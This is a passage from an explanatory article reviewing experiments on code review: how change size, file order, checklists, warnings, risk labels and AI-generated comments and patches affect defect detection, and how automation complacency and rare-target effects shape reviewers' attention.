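The results on order were inconclusive. Eighteen participants reviewed two large changes, one in a good order and one in a bad order, with each file kept whole. They found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Another 18 saw orders that could mix pieces of different files. Their median was again higher with the good order, but their mean was slightly higher with the bad one. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, and because people dropped out unevenly, they had to analyse three small groups separately. Participants did tend to notice the difference, with 26 saying that the change in the worse order was more complicated and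 13 saying the opposite.

A better grouping could help with every file, because it makes the change easier to understand. Moving a file to the top pushes another file down, so it helps only if the tool can predict where the defects are or where they would do the most harm. The rates for both defects in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible gain. If the detection rate falls evenly from 57% for the first of five files to 40% for the last, a defect in a random position has a 48% chance of being caught. A tool that put the defective file first half the time, and otherwise placed it at random, would raise that chance to about 52%. A tool that steered reviewers towards the wrong files would lower it.

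### Reading the tests first

Some programmers recommend starting a review with the tests. A test is code that runs the production code, which does the actual work, and checks the result. A test for the shop might create an order of exactly 50 euros and check that shipping is free. By reading the tests first, the reviewer learns what the change should do before seeing how it does it. However, a wrong test can let silent defects through for years.

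In *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues had 92 developers carry out more than 150 reviews of two changes to a small Java game. Some reviews began with the tests and others with the production code. The researchers had planted functional bugs and problems that make code harder to maintain, such as misleading names.

| | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
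| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability issues found in tests | 18% | 13% |
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability issues found in production code | 8% | 21% |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s |

Only the differences in test bugs and in production maintainability issues were significant. Starting with the tests more than doubled the detection rate for test bugs, but reviewers then missed most of the maintainability issues in the production code. It had no clear effect on the detection of production bugs, which are usually the main concern. In a third set of reviews, participants who saw no tests found 28% of the production bugs, the same as those who read the tests first. Reading the tests therefore doesn't seem to have helped reviewers understand the production code well enough to find more bugs in it.

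The experiment tested more than order. The review tool showed either the tests or the production code first and hid the other part until participants pressed a button, which added a little interface friction. Listing the tests first but keeping everything on one page might have a weaker effect.

In a separate survey of 103 developers, 18% said they always or almost always started with the tests. Of those who didn't, 35% said they were just following the order in their review tool. Two of the nine developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed said they followed the tool's order so that they wouldn't miss a file. A tool that encourages reviewers to choose their own order should therefore show which files they have not yet opened.

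### Larger changes and working memory

Baum and colleagues obtained much clearer results for size than for order. Reviewers saw 31 lines in two files for the small change, and 233 and 490 lines in seven files each for the two large ones. All three changes contained seeded defects. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% of those in the large ones.

Some defects are harder to find than others, so the researchers also compared defects of a single type. In the small change, a function that moves a column takes the column's old position and then its new one, but another piece of code calls it with the two swapped. Of the 50 participants, 38 (76%) found this defect. The 490-line change contained two swaps of the same kind, and reviewers found them only 32% to 40% of the time, depending on the defect and on whether they read that change before or after the other large one.

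Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness could account for part of the gap. It probably isn't the main reason, because detection of the swaps was about the same in the first large review as in the second. Speed is a stronger rival explanation. Participants averaged 8.5 minutes on the small change, or about 16 seconds per line, compared with about 7 seconds per line on the 233-line change and 3 on the 490-line one. Across all the reviews, people who took longer found more defects, about one more for every extra 15 minutes. Baum and colleagues leave open whether large changes overload reviewers or merely lead them to read faster.

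At the end of the session, 45 participants took a working memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. Their scores had almost no relation to the total number of defects they found, although people with more working memory should cope better if overload were the main problem. The exception was delocalised defects, which a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from several parts of the code. The rank correlation was 0.24 for these and −0.01 for all other defects. The swapped positions are a delocalised defect, and so is the shop's `subtotal`, whose definition is in another file. The experiment had only six such defects, and many people with high scores missed most of them. Detection on the large changes also did not drop clearly more for people with lower scores.

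These results make working memory a less likely explanation for the effect of file position. The discount defect was a mismatch between a function and the documentation directly above it, so a reviewer could find it without remembering anything from another file. A decline in attention, or in the time people are willing to spend, is a more likely explanation. For delocalised defects, an interface can reduce how much reviewers must remember by showing the two relevant pieces of code together.

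The figures from Rahman and colleagues seem to show a different effect of size. The latent-bug label applied to more than 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files, only 35% in those with ten, and more than 59% in those with over 20. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. However, the label only records whether a fix came later, not what share of the existing bugs a reviewer caught. Small pull requests may also simply be more common in parts of a project that developers are constantly repairing. The results from Baum and colleagues, who used seeded defects, are better evidence on detection, and they favour small changes.

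### Splitting a mixed change

When teams can't make the work smaller, they can divide it into several pull requests. This is most natural when a change mixes unrelated things, for example when an agent adds a feature and also tidies old code. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) describes an experiment with 28 professional developers and students. Half reviewed a single pull request that combined a new feature with a refactoring, and the other half reviewed the same code as two pull requests. The code was about 100 lines across seven files and contained three seeded defects.

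| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 s | 759 s | 0.66 |

Splitting the change did not help reviewers find more defects. The detection rate was 48% for the mixed version and 40% for the separate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting also did not save a significant amount of time. The only significant result was a drop in false alarms. For instance, one reviewer of the mixed version objected that only one class used a certain method, when several did. Reviewers may find it easier to check such a suspicion before writing it down when there is less unrelated code to look through.

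Even this result is fragile. It rests on seven remarks, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. One researcher classified each remark that didn't identify a seeded defect as either a false alarm or a suggested improvement. There were 13 such remarks for the mixed version and 20 for the separate one, so reclassifying a few could remove the difference.

The lack of a gain in detection doesn't conflict with the advantage Baum and colleagues found for small changes. Their reviewers had far less code to read in the small change, whereas here both groups read the same 100 lines, which may be few enough to handle in one piece. In an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, however, summarised in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, students who worked with separated changes did better on review tasks in a similar amount of time. Splitting could matter more for a change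 of several hundred lines, particularly if reviewers then read each part as slowly or quickly as they would read a small change.

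## Do checklists, warnings and comments beside the code help reviewers or distract them?

Small changes and a sensible file order make careful reading easier, but they don't show reviewers what to look for. A reviewer of the shop's pull request who is checking the comparison sign can read `subtotal` without questioning it. The review tool could direct attention by displaying something next to the code, such as a reminder to check how discounts work, a warning that changes to this file have often caused bugs, or a comment by a colleague or an AI model about one line. A comment on the right line should help more than a general reminder, but it may draw attention away from defects elsewhere.

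### Asking for a security review

The simplest aid is a sentence telling reviewers what to focus on. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested such a sentence on 150 people, mostly software engineers. They reviewed 160 lines of Java code that let users register with a web service. The researchers had planted two defects in the code, both vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). When the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the whole database query, including personal data, to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

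The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group got no special instruction. The second group read a definition of a vulnerability and a note that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two groups read the same text and also got a checklist, with 22 questions for one group and seven questions tailored to the change for the other. Both checklists covered the two vulnerabilities.

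| Condition | People | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

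With the instruction, the detection rate across both vulnerabilities rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times as high, which is a very large effect for a few lines of text. The paper describes people with the instruction as "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Many people in the control group apparently had the necessary knowledge but were focusing on other aspects of the code. One said, "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Three said that finding the outdated algorithm was not their responsibility. The instruction may therefore have changed what people considered worth reporting as well as what they noticed. Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms, so their results don't distinguish these two effects. However, participants got credit only for identifying the actual vulnerability,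 so general suspicion alone would not have earned it.

The same kind of instruction also affects how people write code. In a study that Braz and colleagues summarise, 40 computer science students wrote a program that stored passwords. Of the 20 who were explicitly told to store them securely, 12 achieved some level of security. None of the other 20, whose task description didn't mention security, stored them securely.

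The experiment couldn't test whether focusing on security makes reviewers miss other bugs, because the vulnerabilities were the only defects seeded in the code. A team that asks for a security review of every change might find fewer defects like the shop's voucher bug.

### What a checklist adds

The checklists had no measurable benefit beyond the instruction. In the two checklist groups combined, 46% found the leak and 63% found the outdated algorithm, compared with 46% and 61% in the group given only the instruction. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences are roughly ±20 percentage points, which rules out a further improvement as large as the one from the instruction, but not a useful gain of 10 points.

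Without the instruction-only group, the experiment would have seemed to show that a checklist raises the detection rate for the leak from 3% to 46%. Braz and colleagues also review older studies of checklists, which had mixed results. In one, students found more defects with a checklist than without any guidance and raised half as many false alarms, while three others found no significant difference. Any benefit over unguided reading might come from telling reviewers that a certain kind of defect matters, and they can read that message much faster than 22 questions.

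Participants' explanations suggest why the questions added so little. Many already knew that MD5 was unsafe and spotted it without help. Others didn't know and couldn't learn it from a question about the algorithm, including one who judged MD5 "a good choice" during the review. A few ignored the checklist or read it only after the review, even though the tool warned them about unanswered items.

Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 considered it helpful, and one described going back to the logging code after reading the relevant question. A checklist can remind people of something they know how to check. In the shop's case, the question "Does the change handle discounts correctly?" might make a reviewer pause at `subtotal`, but they would still need to find its definition.

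### Warning reviewers that a change has a flaw

A tool can go further and tell reviewers that something is wrong. In an earlier experiment, *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 participants, mostly software practitioners, review a change to a system for managing holidays. The change had one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by the program not checking its input. One version allowed SQL injection, a standard example in security textbooks. The program inserted a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could type in part of a command and have the database run it. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of holiday days and receive money instead of paying.

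After the first review, the researchers told participants that the change had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after the warning, among those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

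The warning helped mainly with the vulnerability that people could recognise from a familiar pattern. Most people who had missed the negative number still missed it when they knew that the 145 lines contained a flaw. They probably struggled to work out how someone could misuse the code. A more specific hint, such as "What happens if this number is negative?", might have helped, but a tool that could give that hint would already have done most of the work of finding the flaw.

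No control group reviewed the code again without the warning, so some of the 20 late finds may have come from rereading alone. An ordinary bug in the same change provides some evidence against this, because 76 people found it in the first review and nobody found it in the second. If rereading were very productive, a few people should have noticed that bug too. However, they were now looking for a vulnerability and had less reason to report anything else. The lack of reports may also mean that the warning narrowed their search.

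The warning also made some people more willing to object. Some of those who reported the SQL injection late said they had noticed it the first time but had not been confident that it was a problem. In signal detection terms, the warning lowered their criterion for reporting a problem without giving them new evidence about the line. A warning that doesn't say where the flaw is can also lead a reviewer to stop at the wrong one. When explaining why they had missed the negative number, participants mentioned eight times that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

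### Comments by other reviewers

In most review tools, reviewers see one another's comments immediately. Someone who reads a colleague's comment about one bug might look for similar bugs and overlook different ones. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 participants, about two thirds of them programmers. Each participant reviewed one of two code changes. Both changes contained three deliberately added defects, two of one kind and one of another. About half of the participants saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar defects. The researchers recorded who found the other two defects.

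In one change, the comment was about a missing check for null, Java's marker for an absent value. The function would crash if it received null. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume the calling code has already checked. In the other change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns a wrong result. Reviewers usually look for corner cases.

| Comment | Defect to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
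|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Another missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Corner case | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Corner case | Null error of a more familiar kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues report it as 12 times higher odds, and the detection rate was about five times as high. They conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other bugs.

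As well as reminding reviewers about null, the comment may have let them know that the missing check counted as a bug in this change, since another reviewer considered it one. Some participants in the other group said they generally don't check for null because they expect valid input. The security instruction also let reviewers know which problems count.

The evidence that comments don't distract is weaker. For both code changes, reviewers who saw a comment about one kind of defect found the other kind somewhat less often. Overall, 27 of 43 (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would probably have revealed only a trivial effect, but a real loss of eight points would matter to most teams. Their results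 give no good reason to hide comments, as scientific journals often do with referees' reports, but they don't rule out that visible comments distract reviewers. All the comments were also correct, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a colleague confidently flags a line that is fine.

### Risk labels

A risk label shows reviewers how likely a change is to contain a defect, but doesn't identify the defect. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues built a tool called Gherald that bases its labels on a project's history. For each change, it displays risk scores for the author, the files and the functions, based on factors such as how much the author has worked on the project and how many bugs were previously fixed in the same file. In the researchers' example, a busy reviewer might quickly approve a junior developer's ten-line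 change because it is short, even though the file has a long history of bugs.

Participants each reviewed three real changes to a Java library, two of which had known defects. They first ranked the changes by risk and then looked for functional defects. The 26 people who used the Gherald tool found 30% of the known defects on average, and the 22 without it found 12%. Half of the Gherald users found at least one defect, compared with 23% of the others. The Gherald users' risk rankings also matched the actual density of defects more closely.

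The result is encouraging but not very firm. The researchers planned for 106 participants but got only 48 usable results. The p-value for the share of defects found is 0.03, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. They also ignored any defects that participants reported beyond the known ones, so without a false alarm rate we can't tell whether the labels made people better at spotting defects or just more suspicious.

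More importantly, the labels in the experiment were accurate, because Yu and colleagues chose changes whose risk scores matched their defects. Real predictions are much less accurate. The researchers tested JITLine, an existing program that predicts which changes will cause bugs, on the history of Qt, a large software project. Only 49% of the changes it flagged had introduced a known bug, and it flagged only 17% of all the changes that had introduced one.

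If labels of this quality raised detection in flagged changes by 18 percentage points, as in the experiment, the average gain across all defective changes would be about three points, because the labels would cover only 17% of them. If the missing label made reviewers slightly less careful with the other 83%, a drop in detection of less than four points there would cancel the gain. The experiment did not test for this kind of complacency.

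False warnings also lead developers to ignore warnings. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers routinely disregarded between 35% and 91% of the warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code for known patterns of bugs.

A tool can also show what a change affects instead of how risky it is. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) summarises an experiment in which 11 practitioners and students did two reviews each, one with a tool that traced the change's effects on other code. They found more bugs with the tool and worked quickly. The sample is tiny, but this kind of help suits defects like the shop's `subtotal`, where the evidence is in another file.

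### Comments written by AI

An AI model can produce a complete list of comments before a person starts reading the code. Tufano and colleagues studied the effect of such a list in an experiment where 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 defects across 12 programs. Some were logic bugs, but most were problems that made the code harder to understand or maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

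A third of the reviews were manual. Another third started from a review by GPT-4, which participants could edit, extend or discard. For the final third, the researchers simulated an ideal AI reviewer. They wrote comments covering every seeded defect, had GPT-4 reword them, and told participants that the comments came from an AI tool.

| | Manual | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the ideal review |
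|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| AI issues kept (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, over 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's comments made the final reviews longer but did not help people find more of the defects planted in the code. Adjusting for the program, the type of defect and the reviewer's experience did not reveal a difference either, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that GPT-4's help halved or doubled the odds of finding a defect.

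The additional issues tended to be minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated severity from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the seeded defects, 1.8 for other issues that people found on their own, and 1.6 for other issues from GPT-4. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the small gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is uncertain. In one program, GPT-4 missed a line that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16, and in another it suggested adding comments to code that was already clear.

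Did the AI comments distract people from the defects that GPT-4 had missed? A simple formula helps here. If the AI finds a share *a* of the defects, and reviewers keep its correct comments and find a share *h* of what remains, the final detection rate is:

D = a + (1 − a) × h

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded defects on average, and the final reviews contained 50%, so participants must have found only about 14% of the defects GPT-4 missed (0.08 divided by 0.58). This figure is rough because it combines a mean with a median, but it is far below the 50% that people found when they worked alone.

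Tufano and colleagues take the small number of additions as a sign that the AI comments biased reviewers. But GPT-4 probably found the easier defects, and people may also tend to miss the ones it missed. Without any distraction, the final detection rate would be 50% if the reviewers alone would have found every defect GPT-4 found, and 71% if GPT-4 and the reviewers found defects independently.

The locations of the comments are better evidence that attention shifted. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's list each commented on about as many lines as manual reviewers, but their lines overlapped more. Their 24 reviews covered 371 different lines, 23% fewer than the manual reviews. This matters most when a change has several reviewers, because if they all start from the same AI list, the second reviewer is less likely to look where the first one didn't.

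GPT-4 is long outdated, so its detection rate is no guide to how many defects current models would find. With an AI that finds 90% of the defects, the formula gives a final rate of about 91% if reviewers find 14% of the rest, and 95% if they find half. People would add little to the total in either case, but at the lower rate about nine defects in a hundred would get through instead of five, all of them missed by the AI. A distraction that barely lowers the overall detection rate can therefore let many more of the remaining defects through.

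The ideal review, now a more relevant comparison, did not save time. People took longer on average with either kind of AI review than without one, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. With the ideal review, people spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes writing them from scratch. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

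Participants kept practically every comment in the ideal review. Since every comment was correct, we can't tell whether participants checked them carefully or trusted them blindly. The AI reviews didn't make people significantly more confident either. Tufano and colleagues suggest that this is because a list of problems doesn't help anyone understand the program.

They recommend showing AI comments only after the reviewer has finished a first pass. The reviewer would still choose where to look, and would then see whatever the AI had found. This would not save time, and the experiment did not test it, so its benefit is still a prediction.

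### Showing AI patches to reviewers

AI can also respond to a human reviewer's comment by proposing a patch, an edit to the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool at Meta. If a reviewer writes that the code should check whether a key exists before using it, the tool drafts the check and displays it under the comment. The author of the change can then apply it with a click.

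Meta ran two randomised trials in late 2024 to find out whether a tool that showed patches from GPT-4o slowed down code reviews. Each trial compared reviews with the tool to reviews without it. In the first trial, both authors and reviewers saw the patches. In the second, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers, who could still open them.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
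|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time the change spent waiting for or under review | +5.5% (p = 0.03) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Total time from submission to closure | +3.0% (p = 0.10) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

Reviewers took longer even when they viewed the patches without approving or rejecting them. Engineers told the researchers that they felt they had to check the AI's code before accepting the change. The tool was meant to save authors work, but it gave reviewers more code to review. In both trials, authors applied the patches for about 11% of the comments that called for a code change, so collapsing the patches did not make them less useful to authors.

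Maddila and colleagues conclude that collapsing the patches solved the problem. They are probably right, but the second trial was not precise enough to prove it. Its p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −4% to +7% for the change in viewing time, so a delay nearly as long as the one in the first trial remains possible. A trial that randomly assigned reviewers to visible or collapsed patches would have compared the two designs directly.

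Every safety measure in Meta's "safety trials" was a length of time. The researchers did not count defects, so the trials can't show whether the extra checking was wasted. Hiding the patches saved time without losing a useful check if reviewers had only been rereading correct patches, but if they sometimes caught a bad one, the collapsed design saved time partly by removing that check. The tool generally showed a patch only if the code could be built and passed the automatic tests, so the errors left for reviewers to catch would mostly be silent defects.

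The collapsed design leaves judging the patch mainly to the author. A similar tool at Google gives this task to reviewers, who see each suggested fix immediately and approve it before the author does. Maddila and colleagues suspect that this burdens reviewers considerably, but Google's report on the tool covers only how often people accepted the fixes, not how much longer the reviews took.

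## Why do people check less when a system is usually right?

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who received only correct AI comments kept nearly all of them. Their trust did no harm there, but people who get used to such a tool may stop checking its output and then accept its first serious mistake. Much of the early research on this problem comes from aviation, where autopilots changed the pilot's job from flying the plane to monitoring the system.

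Researchers call this automation complacency. It overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking at other information. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the aid gave no warning. For example, a reviewer approves code with the shop's voucher bug because all the tests passed. It also leads to errors of commission, when a person acts on the aid's wrong advice, such as when an author applies a faulty AI patch.

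### Watching gauges while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Twenty-four adults did three flight tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges.

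The pointers on the gauges constantly wavered around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of them shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction. Usually the automation detected the malfunction, turned on a red warning light and fixed it within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

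For half of the participants, the automation was equally reliable in every ten-minute block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and nine for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from block to block.

In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the group whose automation had constant reliability. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up, although both groups had done equally well at monitoring the gauges by hand during practice.

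Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and each later experience that goes the same way reinforces that view. Varying reliability prevents them from forming a fixed view.

The result only partly supports the idea that people check less because a system is usually right. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven. But each level had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference, and other studies did find one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) summarises research in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

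*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a similar study. People who watched the engine gauges themselves detected 70% of malfunctions, while those who supervised an automated system detected less than 40%. Pilots did better but detected less than 60%. Failures were far more frequent in these experiments than in most real equipment. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a session, and many participants missed the failure when they had other tasks.

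### Competing tasks and ready-made answers

The effect depended on the other tasks. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues report that people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. Boredom or blind trust in the machine would have hurt their performance in that condition too.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias occurs in teams as well as in individuals, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Attention is central to their explanation of both problems, because a person can overlook contrary evidence while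 attending to something else, or look at it without really processing it.

Some older results don't fit this pattern as well. Gawron describes a study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with different parts of the flight control automated. The pilots missed failures only in the parts they controlled by hand. But Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that in simpler tracking tasks, people noticed failures faster when they were in control. Rouse suggests an explanation that Gawron considers plausible. Doing a task yourself helps if it gives you cues about failures and leaves you enough capacity to use them, and otherwise it only adds to your workload. A programmer who writes a function by hand gets many such cues, for example when a voucher doesn't fit the formula, and loses them when an agent writes it.

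An experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, also in Gawron's review, comes closer to automation bias. Thirty maritime students dealt with disturbances in a ship's systems. One kind of support diagnosed the problem automatically, while the other gave the same advice only after the student had entered values from the affected subsystems. Students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic version, although the review doesn't report how large the difference was. Since the advice was the same, the difference must come from how students got it, and entering the values may have made them look at the evidence.

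### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without automation. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research. Reducing prevalence from 50% to 1% raised the share of missed targets from 7% to 30%, even though people could look for as long as they wanted.

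In a later experiment, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. One condition had 20 weapons in 40 bags, and the other had the same 20 weapons in 1,000 bags. The researchers report in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people missed about twice as many weapons in the second condition.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session.

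| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues' search task | 7% (50% prevalence) | 30% (1%) |
| Weapons in luggage | about 20% (50%) | about 40% (2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Items in a phone game about airport security | 8% (each item above 1%) | 73% (each item below 0.15%) |

The last row comes from millions of searches in the game Airport Scanner. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses those searches, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports the detection rates. Forbidden items of some kind appeared much more often than any one of the rarest items. Someone who reviews an agent's code could be in a similar position, finding small bugs every day but almost never seeing a command that deletes customer data. The game's figures may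 exaggerate the effect of rarity, though, because the rare items were different objects from the common ones and players had little chance to learn what the rare ones looked like.

The radiologists' results are more convincing because the cases were the same in both settings. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not significant. The signal detection criterion, c, was about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag a case in the clinic, where cancer was rare. Sensitivity, d', was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with 50 cancers that difference could be due to chance.

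Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than prevalence. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should care more about patients who appear to be real. But a false alarm in the laboratory didn't send a healthy woman for further tests, and that would also make people more willing to flag a case.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports the shift in c. When targets were rare, c was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and d' did not change consistently. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which often happens when journals prefer striking results. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough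 data to include.

Caruso and colleagues describe two mechanisms. One is a higher threshold for calling something a target. The other is a quitting threshold, the time a person spends searching before deciding that there is nothing to find. A reviewer who closes the diff after a quick look has quit early, and being more willing to object won't help them catch errors in lines they never read. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose lapses of attention as another cause after an experiment with 60 people. Such lapses should also lower d', so this explanation is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, unless the lapses were too few to show up there.

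In experiments where people got feedback after each search on whether they were right, the shift in c was larger by about one standard deviation, with a wide margin of error. Repeatedly hearing "correct, nothing there" probably teaches people not to expect a target. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, this shift appeared only with feedback. When people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback, they can even shift the other way and stretch a category as its members become rarer.

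For this reason, laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rarity affects code reviewers, who seldom learn whether an approval was right. Without feedback, a reviewer who rarely sees a serious bug might begin to treat clumsy variable names as serious. However, a long run of approvals without complaints may work much like feedback, and unnoticed defects would lengthen that run.

The effect is also hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as expected if they mainly lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

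### Is it a mistake to check less?

A rational reviewer should become more reluctant to object when flaws are rare. By the rule for β given by Peh and colleagues, if 1% of items are flawed and the stakes are equal, the evidence should be at least 99 times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. In the signal detection model, the best criterion and the resulting detection rate are:

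c = ln(β) / d'

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, the best c is 0 when half the items are flawed, which gives a detection rate of 84%. When 1% are flawed, the best c is 2.3 and the detection rate falls to 10%. By this standard, people who still find 60% or 70% of rare targets are too suspicious. But if a missed flaw does 99 times as much harm as a needless objection, β is 1 again, and the reviewer should be no more reluctant to object than when half the items are flawed.

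Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise machines, raised an objection to the research on complacency. Someone with several things to monitor should check each one as often as its failures justify. They should therefore check a reliable system rarely, which means they will miss some failures even with a perfect strategy. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that the person checked less often than the best strategy required, not just that they missed a failure.

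A rough calculation shows how looking at the gauges less often affects detection. Suppose that one look is enough to see a fault and that a person looks at regular intervals. Faults last ten seconds, so someone who looks every ten seconds catches them all, which takes 60 looks per block. Someone who looks every 25 seconds catches 40% with 24 looks. This person may reasonably have decided that the joystick needs attention more, since the instructions told participants to concentrate on the other tasks and the computer fixed any fault they missed.

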